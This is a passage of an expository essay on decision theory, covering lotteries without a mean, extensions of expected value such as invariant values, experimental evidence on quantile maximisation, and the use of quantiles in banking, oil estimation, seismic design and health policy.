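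Both sums contain the same terms, and other orders can give any total, including plus or minus infinity. Nover and Hájek argue that no order is privileged, so the game has no mean. Expected utility theory therefore gives no way to compare it with a sure 0, or even with the Altadena game, which always pays 1 more. Terrence Fine showed that a standard set of axioms doesn't settle the matter either, because it is consistent with giving the Pasadena game any value.

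The Cauchy distribution is a continuous example of the same problem. Its density, 1/(π(1 + x²)), is a symmetric hump around 0 with very thick tails. The gains contribute plus infinity to the mean and the losses contribute minus infinity, so the mean is undefined.

### Finite values from the other rules

Most of the rules that replace the mean have no difficulty with these lotteries:

| Rule | St Petersburg | Pasadena | Cauchy |
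|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | infinite | undefined | undefined |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean of quartiles | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Mean of quantiles, n = 1,024 | 10.01 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 4 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Huber's estimator, cap of 50 | 6.8 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Expectile, β = 1 | infinite | undefined | undefined |
| Rank-dependent utility, r(p) = p² | 3 | minus infinity | minus infinity |

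Every rule that gives a finite value here also ranks Petrograd above St Petersburg, and the median, trimmed mean, mean of quantiles and Huber's estimator rank Altadena above Pasadena. In each case the two games' values differ by exactly 1.

Expectiles don't help when a distribution has no mean, because they still count extreme outcomes in full. With r(p) = p², the weight of large prizes shrinks fast enough to give the St Petersburg game a finite value, but not a game that pays 4ᵏ. This function also roughly doubles the weight of the rarest losses, which makes the problem worse when losses have no limit.

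The finite values depend heavily on each rule's cutoff. When n is a power of 2, the St Petersburg game has n/2 of its n − 1 cut points at 2, n/4 at 4, and so on, up to a single cut point at n. Each group adds n to the total. With n = 1,024 there are ten groups, so the mean of quantiles is 10 × 1,024/1,023, or about 10. With n at about a million, it is 20. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, think most people would pay no more than $25 to play. The mean of quantiles reaches 25 when n is about 34 million, but nothing about the game gives a reason to choose that n.

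### Armstrong's second question

Armstrong knew that the mean of quantiles might settle down as n grows even for some lotteries without a mean, and asked whether the limit was an effective way of extending the mean to them. It plainly isn't for the St Petersburg game, where the average grows without limit. His own example was the Cauchy distribution, whose τ-quantile is

Q(τ) = tan(π(τ − ½)).

With n = 10, the cut points are 0, ±0.32, ±0.73, ±1.38 and ±3.08, which average 0. The positive and negative cut points cancel for every n, so the limit is 0. If we add 5 to every outcome, the limit is 5. Most people would expect these values from the distribution's symmetry.

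The result depends on treating both tails alike. If we ignore everything below −n and above n, the mean of what remains of the Cauchy distribution is 0. If we instead ignore everything below −n and above 2n, the mean approaches (log 2)/π, or about 0.22, as n grows. *The truncated Cauchy paradox* points out that we can get any value by choosing how the interval grows.

Even a symmetrical cut of the tails can be made in two ways. Mathematicians usually cut at equal values, −y and y, and call the limit as y grows a Cauchy principal value. Armstrong noted that his average is more like cutting equal probability from each tail, because it is the limit of the area under the quantile curve between x and 1 − x as x shrinks to zero.

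In a St Petersburg game with alternating signs, the player gets 2 with probability 1/2, loses 4 with probability 1/4, gets 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Every outcome contributes either 1 or −1 to the mean. If we leave out gains and losses larger than some cutoff, the total alternates between 1 and 0 as the cutoff grows. If we instead cut equal probabilities from the two tails, we often remove only part of an outcome's probability, and the total moves back and forth between 1/3 and 2/3 as we cut less, so neither method gives a limit.

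Lopsided tails can also make the mean of quantiles grow without limit. If we make the positive half of the Cauchy distribution twice as likely as the negative half, the mean of quantiles rises by about 0.49 each time n grows tenfold.

Armstrong had found other cases without a limit, and in all of them the quantiles grew faster than any power of 1/x. He wondered whether ruling out such growth would guarantee a limit. It wouldn't, because the alternating game has no limit even though its quantiles never exceed a fixed multiple of 1/x.

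### Weak expectations and principal values

Philosophers were studying closely related limits before Armstrong asked his question. Kenny Easwaran proposed one in *Strong and weak expectations* (2008). Suppose someone plays a game n times and averages the results. A number is the game's weak expectation if, for any margin we choose, the probability that the average is within that margin of the number approaches 1 as n grows. The weak expectation equals the ordinary mean whenever there is one. It is log 2 for the Pasadena game and 1 + log 2 for the Altadena game, so the Altadena game ranks higher. The mathematical idea is older, and *The mean* (2012) credits it to Andrey Kolmogorov.

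Easwaran argued that a person who repeatedly pays slightly more than log 2 for the Pasadena game will very probably end up behind, so she should also use log 2 as a guide to a single play. Sprenger and Heesen reply that this works only if she may ignore improbable outcomes. If she ignores only the worst ones, the average of many plays becomes infinitely good, and if she ignores only the best ones, it becomes infinitely bad. Insisting that she ignore both ends evenly assumes the answer. This objection also applies to Armstrong's limit.

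Some think weak expectations matter only if utility is bounded. People with different bounded utility functions may put different prices on a single Pasadena game, but their prices for the average of n games all approach log 2 as n grows. In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth.

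Weak expectations also don't cover the Cauchy distribution. The average of a million independent Cauchy results has the same distribution as a single result, so averaging more results doesn't bring the average closer to any fixed value. In *Principal Values and Weak Expectations* (2014), Easwaran therefore turned to principal values, which are found by cutting off both tails at equal distances from zero and taking the limit as the cuts move outward. This gives the Cauchy distribution a value of 0. He accepted a principal value only if it is stable, meaning that adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the value.

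A two-sided St Petersburg game shows why he needed this condition. A coin toss determines whether the player receives or pays the usual amount, so the outcomes 2ᵏ and −2ᵏ are equally likely. Cuts at −y and y always leave a total of 0. Suppose we now add 1 to every outcome. A cut at 64 keeps the loss of 63 but removes the matching gain of 65, leaving a total of 0.48. A cut at 65 keeps both, leaving 0.98. The total keeps jumping between about 0.5 and about 1, however far out we cut.

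Wilkinson's 2022 working paper *The unexpected value of the future* explains why this is worrying. Value may have no natural zero, just as the zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary, and a way of evaluating lotteries shouldn't depend on where we put it. Wilkinson avoids the problem by cutting a probability ε from each end and taking the limit as ε goes to zero:

IV(X) = lim ∫ Q(τ) dτ, for τ from ε to 1 − ε.

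He calls this the invariant value, and discusses it more fully in *Flummoxing expectations* (2024). It is very nearly Armstrong's proposal, but the two can differ. For the two-sided game, the invariant value is 0, while Armstrong's cut points with n = 8 are −8, −4, −2, −2, 2, 2 and 4, which average about −1.14. The average is below 0 because some cut points fall exactly on the border between two outcomes, where the quantile is usually defined as the lower one. The average is close to −1 whenever n is a large power of 2 and exactly 0 whenever n is odd, so it has no limit as n grows.

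| Method | Pasadena | Cauchy | Two-sided St Petersburg | The same, plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak expectation | 0.69 | none | none | none |
| Principal value | 0.69 | 0 | 0, but unstable | none |
| Limit of the mean of quantiles | 0.69 | 0 | none | none |
| Invariant value | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four methods agree with the ordinary mean when it exists. According to Wilkinson, invariant values also preserve every ranking that weak expectations and stable principal values provide.

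### The price of covering more cases

Armstrong wanted his extension to be additive, so that the value of two lotteries together would be the sum of their separate values. Weak expectations have this property, even for lotteries that depend on each other. If the average result of each lottery converges over many plays, the average of their sum converges to the sum of the two limits.

No method can keep this property and give finite values to lotteries with much thicker tails. Puccetti, Rigo and colleagues (2017), in *Centers of probability measures without the mean*, give an example that we can describe as a debt and two tickets. The debt is the amount that the St Petersburg game would pay. Each ticket pays 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8, and so on. There are two ways to arrange the payments:

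- Both tickets pay half the debt. The total is always 0.
- A coin toss picks one ticket to pay the whole debt, and the other ticket pays 1. The total is always 1.

The debt and the tickets have the same distributions in both arrangements. If each had a finite value that depended only on its distribution, and values were additive, their total value would have to be both 0 and 1.

The Cauchy distribution leads to the same contradiction. Puccetti and colleagues proved that, for any C between about −0.66 and 0.66, three standard Cauchy variables can depend on each other so that they always add up to C. Their sum then has an invariant value of C, even though each variable has an invariant value of 0.

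They also found that such contradictions can't arise if x times the probability of a result above x or below −x goes to zero as x grows. The Pasadena game satisfies this condition, but the Cauchy distribution doesn't. Someone extending the mean therefore has to choose whether to stop at games like Pasadena, where values still add up, or include the Cauchy distribution and lose that property.

### The value of the long-run future

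Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that this problem may affect every moral choice we make, not just choices in imaginary games. The argument assumes that lives count equally whenever they occur, that an outcome's value is the sum of the value in those lives, and that we should compare options by expected value.

His argument looks beyond the point where our evidence can tell us anything specific about events. Suppose life spreads through space in clusters that the expansion of the universe eventually cuts off from one another. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, independently of the rest. The total value is proportional to how long all the clusters last, added together, and may be positive or negative, depending on whether the lives in them are good or bad. Wilkinson approximates the result with what he calls the Aquila game, whose density is

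p(v) = a / (b + |v|√|v|),

for some positive a and b. Its tails are even thicker than those of the Cauchy distribution, so it has no mean. If we give this model any probability above zero, the value of the future as a whole has no mean either, whatever else we believe. Expected value theory then can't tell us whether it is better to save a child's life or do nothing.

In this model, the total is certain to be finite but has an infinite mean only when clusters reproduce exactly as fast as they die out. Wilkinson says that the model has no mean whenever they reproduce at least that fast. But if they reproduce faster, there is some chance that they never all die out, which makes the total infinite, a possibility he sets aside. If they reproduce more slowly, the mean is finite. Uncertainty about the rates can still make the mean infinite, though, because the expected total grows in inverse proportion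 to the gap between the rates. Someone who considers every small gap equally likely gets an infinite average.

Wilkinson tests each extension of expected value on choices involving the Aquila game. The game has no weak expectation. Relative expectation theory, which Mark Colyvan proposed in 2008, averages the differences between two options instead of valuing each separately. A version that compares options quantile by quantile correctly ranks saving the child as better, since this improves every quantile by the same amount. But it can't compare the Aquila game with a guaranteed value of 0, so it provides no guidance on reducing the risk of extinction.

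Taking the invariant value of the difference between two options deals with all of Wilkinson's cases, as do some extensions based on principal values. (Wilkinson said in his working paper that the Aquila game has no stable principal value, but he corrected this in the published version.) The method violates independence, although Wilkinson cites results showing that any theory that keeps independence must give up some other plausible condition. He also considers the objection that approaching both ends at the same speed is arbitrary, and replies that no other way values every symmetrical lottery at its centre.

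If the future is more likely to be good than bad, the method implies that any increase in the probability of long-term survival, however small, is better than any finite benefit to people alive today. Wilkinson suspects that no faithful extension of expected value can avoid this implication.

The alternative is to give up risk neutrality. With a utility function that flattens out in both directions, extreme futures matter less and the expected utility can be finite. Wilkinson's example, the square root of the value, isn't flat enough for the Aquila game, because the resulting utilities have tails like those of the Cauchy distribution, but the cube root is. Every unbounded utility function fails for some lottery with thicker tails, so only a bounded one is safe in every case. Buchak's theory needs a larger change. It would have to weight gains and losses separately, each from its own end of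 the distribution, which Wilkinson thinks even its supporters may find ad hoc.

He calls this a surprising argument for risk sensitivity, but gives several reasons to resist it. The attitude to risk would come from the need to avoid undefined means, not from anyone's preferences. It might be better to work out the right attitude to risk from simple choices, and then apply it to complicated ones. There are also independent arguments for risk neutrality about moral value, including a theorem by John Harsanyi.

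These objections apply to medians and trimmed means too, which Wilkinson doesn't discuss. Both would favour saving the child. A trimmed mean would also put a finite value on a small reduction in the risk of extinction, so a large enough benefit to people today could outweigh it. Wilkinson thinks invariant values make this departure from risk neutrality unnecessary for the Aquila game. But he accepts that the argument for it could apply again if a better model of the future produced a distribution that invariant values couldn't handle.

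## Do people and institutions choose by quantiles?

Economists had studied quantile maximisation for more than thirty years before anyone checked how many people choose that way. In February and March 2020, de Castro and colleagues ran an experiment with 61 undergraduates at the University of Arizona. In the first part, each student made 242 choices between two lotteries. Lottery A paid $6 or $10. Lottery B paid $2 or $16 in half of the choices and $2 or $24 in the rest. Each half covered all 121 combinations of p, the probability of getting $6 from A, and q, the probability of getting $2 from B, with both varying from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The students earned real money from one randomly selected decision.

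Both of A's pay-offs lie between B's two pay-offs, so a quantile maximiser takes B if q is below her τ, and A otherwise. She doesn't care how likely A is to pay 6 instead of 10, or whether B's prize is 16 or 24. An expected utility maximiser takes all of this into account.

De Castro and colleagues fitted two models to each student's choices, each with one adjustable number. In the expected utility model, x dollars have a utility of x^γ, and a γ below 1 means that the student is cautious. In the quantile model, the number is τ. Nobody chooses with perfect consistency, so both models allow for error. The probability of choosing B is

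1 / (1 + e^(−D/2)),

where D is B's expected utility minus A's in the first model, and B's τ-quantile minus A's in the second. They estimated the γ and the τ that made each student's actual choices most likely, and then counted how many choices each model predicted correctly.

In the second part, the students picked a rule for a computer program, which made another 121 choices for them. They did this eight times, with different pay-offs. Three of the six rules maximised an average, either of earnings, of their square root or of their square. The other three maximised the amount that the student had at least a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of earning. The average-earnings rule and the 50% rule were the most popular.

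| How they classified the 61 students | Quantile | Expected utility | Tie or mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better predictions, counting B as predicted above a probability of 0.4 | 21 | 38 | 2 |
| The same, above 0.5 | 19 | 40 | 2 |
| The same, above 0.6 | 25 | 35 | 1 |
| Picked rules of one kind at least 5 times out of 8 | 19 | 29 | 13 |
| Picked rules of one kind at least 7 times out of 8 | 10 | 12 | 39 |

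They concluded that the quantile model does better for 30–50% of people, depending on the measure. The version published in 2022 gives 32–55%. The mean estimate of τ was 0.42, and about 80% of the students had estimates between 0.3 and 0.6. These estimates are less precise than they look because the probabilities moved in steps of 0.1, so someone with a τ of 0.41 would make the same 242 choices as someone with a τ of 0.49.

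### What the experiment can show

The two models are hard to tell apart with these lotteries. Someone who maximises the mean and someone who maximises the median would agree on at least 197 of the 242 choices. It is unsurprising, then, that expected utility's success rate was on average less than one percentage point higher than the median model's.

The larger prize gives a sharper test, because it shouldn't affect a quantile maximiser. The students chose B more often when the prize was 24, so as a group they weren't pure quantile maximisers. But they responded less than the expected utility model predicts for a fixed γ. When the prize went up, the average γ fell from 0.96 to 0.77 for women and from 1.04 to 0.86 for men, while the estimates of τ barely changed. De Castro and colleagues point out that we would also see this if someone ignored the size of the prize.

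A student could make the same choices as a quantile maximiser without having a general policy of comparing quantiles. She could follow a rule of thumb, such as taking B unless the chance of getting only $2 is 40% or more. An experiment would need lotteries with more outcomes, or pairs in which the pay-offs overlap differently, to distinguish such a rule from quantile maximisation.

The second part avoids the statistical modelling, but half of the rules on offer were quantile rules, so a student who picked at random would have a 36% chance of choosing them at least five times out of eight. If all 61 students had picked at random, about 22 would have counted as quantile maximisers, compared with the 19 who actually did. The stricter standard is more informative, because ten students chose quantile rules at least seven times and random picking would produce only about two. Some students therefore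 preferred quantile rules, perhaps partly because "at least a 50% chance of earning" is easier to understand than the average square root of earnings.

The biggest limitation is that the study compared quantile maximisation only with expected utility, using one particular family of utility functions. In rank-dependent utility and prospect theory, people can weight probabilities unequally, as many experiments have found they do. A person whose weights change steeply around some probability will behave partly like a quantile maximiser and partly like an expected utility maximiser. The students' combined choices looked like such a mixture. De Castro and colleagues acknowledge that a model with both probability weights and a curved utility function would presumably fit better, though with more adjustable numbers. They also doubt that people would stick to the same quantile if the prize were a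 million dollars.

Zeisberger (2022), in *Do people care about loss probabilities?*, offers another possible explanation. In a series of experiments, people paid special attention to the probability of losing, in a way that neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory predicts. Zeisberger suggests that the value people give to outcomes jumps where losses become gains. Someone who values outcomes this way cares a lot about whether the chance of a loss is 10% or 20%. She may look like a quantile maximiser in some choices, but she is still adding up values weighted by probabilities. The Arizona lotteries had no losses, though a student who could have had a sure $6 may well think of $2 as a loss.

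### Later evidence about individuals

The closest follow-up to the Arizona study shares two authors with it, so it isn't an independent replication. In *Experiments on portfolio selection* (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, 2022), 71 students divided money between two assets in 90 tasks. This time the researchers compared the quantile model with the mean-variance model, in which an investor values a portfolio by its mean minus a penalty for its variance. The mean-variance model did better when they grouped the results by person, but the quantile model generally did better when they grouped them by task.

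The individual tasks show where each model goes wrong. When students divided their money between a sure 2 and an asset equally likely to pay anything from 0 to 20, most put less than a quarter in the safe asset, which is close to what the quantile model predicts for all but the most cautious. As the safe pay-off rose, the students moved their money to it gradually, whereas a quantile maximiser would have switched all of it at once. When one asset paid between 18 and 38 and the other between 0 and 20, many still put some money in the worse one. The researchers think that people choose by quantiles when the difference between two distributions is easy to see, and spread their money when it isn't.

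Liu, de Castro and Galvao (2026), in *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation*, estimated τ outside the laboratory, using data on the spending and assets of 525 American households from 2005 to 2009. They assumed that each household follows de Castro and Galvao's recursion, which applies the quantile at every stage. Under that assumption, τ can be inferred from how spending grows in response to the returns on two kinds of assets. Their estimate was 0.402, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.342 to 0.463.

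This is very close to 0.42, but it doesn't confirm that households maximise quantiles, because the method assumes they do and doesn't compare that assumption with a rival model. The estimated weight that households give to the next period is also a warning sign. It is 1.197, with a confidence interval entirely above 1, but the theory requires it to be below 1.

### The Federal Reserve

Montes-Rojas, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule*, applied the same recursive theory to the US central bank. They assumed that the Fed's utility in each quarter is

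−½(π − π\*)² − ½λy² − ½δ(i − i₋₁)²,

where π is inflation, π\* is its target (about 2% a year), y is the gap between actual and potential output, i is the interest rate and i₋₁ is the previous quarter's rate. The Fed therefore dislikes missing its inflation target, output gaps and sudden changes in the interest rate. They set λ at 1 and δ at 0.1.

Using quarterly data from late 1954 to mid-2025, they estimated how inflation and output depend on the previous quarter's conditions, and how large the random shocks are. They then calculated the best interest rate in every quarter for each τ from 0.01 to 0.99, and recorded the τ whose best rate was closest to the actual rate.

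The implied τ was high most of the time, which the paper interprets as a sign of a "dovish" Fed that worries little about bad outcomes. It fell sharply in some periods, including the oil crisis of the 1970s, Paul Volcker's fight against inflation around 1980, the financial crisis of 2008 and the aftermath of the pandemic. The pattern was much the same with other values of λ or with only data from after 1979.

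The study describes policy in terms of τ but doesn't test whether the Fed maximises a quantile. With a new τ every quarter, the model can match a wide range of interest rates, and the study doesn't compare its fit with a standard model's. The study's estimates also show inflation rising slightly after the Fed raises rates. Economists usually attribute this to central banks raising rates when they expect inflation. Montes-Rojas and colleagues accept that these estimates don't describe cause and effect, yet they use them to work out what the Fed should have done.

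The labels are doubtful too. In their formula, the best interest rate under given conditions never falls as τ rises, so an unexpectedly high rate should imply a high τ. But they associate periods of rising rates with a low τ and a "hawkish" Fed.

### Value at risk

Quantiles have a much clearer role in banking. A bank's value at risk is a quantile of its losses over a fixed period. If its ten-day value at risk at the 99% level is $50 million, it has at most a 1% chance of losing more than that in ten days. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, let banks use this measure to calculate how much capital they must hold against market losses.

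After the financial crisis of 2008, the committee decided to replace value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. It proposed the change in 2012 and adopted it in a standard of January 2016. Its main reason was that value at risk does not measure the size of losses beyond the chosen level. Suppose a trader receives 10 for a contract that requires her to pay 1,000 with probability 0.009. The chance of a loss is below 1%, so the contract shows no loss at the 99% level. But the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases is 350. A bank that watches only the quantile can take on many risks of this kind without having to hold more capital. Academic critics had also complained since the 1990s that value at risk can go up when a bank spreads its risks.

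The committee set the new measure, expected shortfall, at the 97.5% level. If losses follow a normal distribution, this is about 2.34 standard deviations above the mean loss, nearly the same as value at risk at 99%, which is about 2.33. Expected shortfall is the higher of the two when extreme losses are more common than the normal distribution implies. The committee kept value at risk for checking banks' models against actual results, because counting how often losses exceed a quantile is easier than checking an average of rare losses.

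None of this means that banks maximise quantiles. De Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2022) note in *Portfolio Selection in Quantile Decision Models* that investment models usually treat value at risk as a constraint. The investor maximises something else, such as the mean return, among the portfolios whose value at risk is acceptable. She might therefore accept a slightly worse 0.01-quantile for a much better mean, as long as she stays within the limit, which someone maximising the 0.01-quantile would never do.

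### Oil fields and earthquakes

Oil and gas companies describe the uncertain production of a well or field by three numbers. P90 is the amount that production has a 90% chance of exceeding, so it is the 0.1-quantile. P50 is the median, and P10 is the 0.9-quantile. These numbers don't rank the options, so a company still has to weigh a better P10 against a worse P90.

One common method in the industry, Swanson's rule, does combine these quantiles, as 0.3 × P90 + 0.4 × P50 + 0.3 × P10. This has the form of a spectral rule, but geologists use it to estimate the mean, not as a substitute for the mean. For a field with a P90 of 10, a P50 of 30 and a P10 of 90, the rule gives 42. If the logarithm of the field's size is normally distributed, the true mean is about 43.

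Companies also have to be careful when they combine estimates for several fields. Suppose ten independent fields each have normally distributed reserves with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 40. Each has a P90 of about 48.7, and these sum to 487. But the P90 of the total is about 838, because all ten fields are very unlikely to have such low reserves at once.

Engineers who design nuclear plants and dams face a different problem because experts disagree about the probabilities. Seismic hazard analysts estimate how often the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level. They combine many models of faults and of how shaking spreads, and give each combination a weight. Designers then need one figure, which can be the weighted mean of the estimates or a quantile, which earthquake engineers call a fractile.

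Suppose nine of ten equally weighted models give an annual chance of severe shaking of one in a million, and the tenth gives one in 10,000. The median and the 0.84-fractile are both one in a million. The mean is about 11 in a million, almost entirely because of the tenth model.

Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued in 2005 that this makes the mean a poor basis for design when the probabilities are very low. They preferred designers to choose a fractile, which makes explicit how confident the designers want to be. Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro defended the mean in a reply the same year, as did Roger Musson. US nuclear regulators referred to the median hazard in their 1997 guidance and to the mean in their 2007 guidance.

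The case for the mean is stronger here than in the other disputes about medians. If the weights are the designer's own probabilities that each model is right, her probability of severe shaking this year is the mean, 11 in a million. If she designs for one in a million, she is acting on a probability she doesn't believe. Even a quantile maximiser needs the mean of the estimates, because she can't find the quantiles of her outcomes until she knows their probabilities.

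This argument depends on treating the weights as probabilities. If they only record how well each model is supported, or if the experts chose the tenth model's weight carelessly, the argument no longer favors the mean. A fractile then limits the effect of one badly chosen weight, much as a median limits the effect of bad data on an estimate.

### Judging health policy by a quantile

Manski and Mullahy suggest that a planner choosing treatments for a whole population could maximise a quantile of the distribution of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) instead of the mean. Health economists use QALYs to measure the benefit of a treatment. A year in full health counts as 1, death counts as 0, and a year in poorer health usually falls in between. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses the mean QALYs across people when it advises on which treatments the National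 Health Service should fund.

Part of their case is about measurement. To find out how bad a condition is, researchers ask members of the public to choose between living with it for some years and living in full health for fewer years. Some people consider certain conditions worse than death, and the standard survey doesn't let them say how much worse. Researchers have therefore estimated the mean with a Tobit model, which fills in the missing answers by assuming that the values follow a normal distribution. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated mean can be badly wrong.

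Quantiles often avoid this problem. Suppose the lowest value a survey can record is −1, and 30% of people are recorded at that level. The median is the same however far below −1 their true values are. But a planner who uses the 0.2-quantile learns only that it is −1 or lower, so the problem remains for the planners who care most about the worst-off.

The method also needs only simple comparisons and does not require a normal distribution. If 40% of people think ten years with a condition are worse than six healthy years, and 55% think they are worse than seven, the median value lies between six and seven healthy years.

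### From possible outcomes to people

The mathematics barely changes when the distribution is over people. A low τ, which represented caution about risk, now represents aversion to inequality. At the extreme, the planner looks only at the worst-off person, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed. A rule that respects stochastic dominance now respects the Pareto principle, provided that the planner doesn't care who gets which outcome. Social choice theorists already called judging by one fixed position in the distribution "positional dictatorship", but Manski and Mullahy know of no earlier practical application.

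A person who ranks her own outcomes needs only her own preferences, but a planner has to decide whether one person is better off than another. Manski and Mullahy solve this by giving d years in full health, followed by death, the same value d for everybody, however much each person enjoys life. That is a reasonable convention, but it is a moral judgement and not something people's choices reveal.

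The planner also needs to be clear about what the quantile is a quantile of. Manski and Mullahy compare the distributions of welfare under two policies, not the distribution of people's gains and losses. The results can point in opposite directions, as in this example with five people:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eve | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 3 |
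| New policy | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Change | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The new policy raises the median from 3 to 4, although three of the five people lose, only one gains and the median change is negative.

Calculating a quantile also takes more information than calculating a mean. For a mean, researchers can find the average value of each health state from a survey and then average over the patients in a trial. They can't calculate a quantile from separate averages or medians, so they need to know how differences in people's health combine with differences in how they value it.

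The arguments for and against quantiles also have a different force when applied to a population. Samuelson defended independence on the ground that only one branch of a lottery ever happens, but in a population every outcome happens to someone. This removes one argument for adding up utilities and makes room for a concern about how people fare compared with one another. It also makes the main defect of quantiles worse, because the people whose outcomes are ignored certainly exist. A median maximiser who ignores the worst 49% of her possible outcomes may avoid them by luck. A health service that goes by the median gives no weight to the recovery of actual patients if they would remain below the median after treatment.

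A lower quantile has the same problem at a different point in the distribution. With a τ of 0.1, the planner pays attention to people near the bottom, but ignores gains for the worst-off 5% that leave them below the 10th percentile. Manski and Mullahy accept that anyone who adopts their approach must decide which quantiles matter. They say it is indefensible to treat the mean, without question, as the only reasonable standard, but they don't say that NICE should stop using it.
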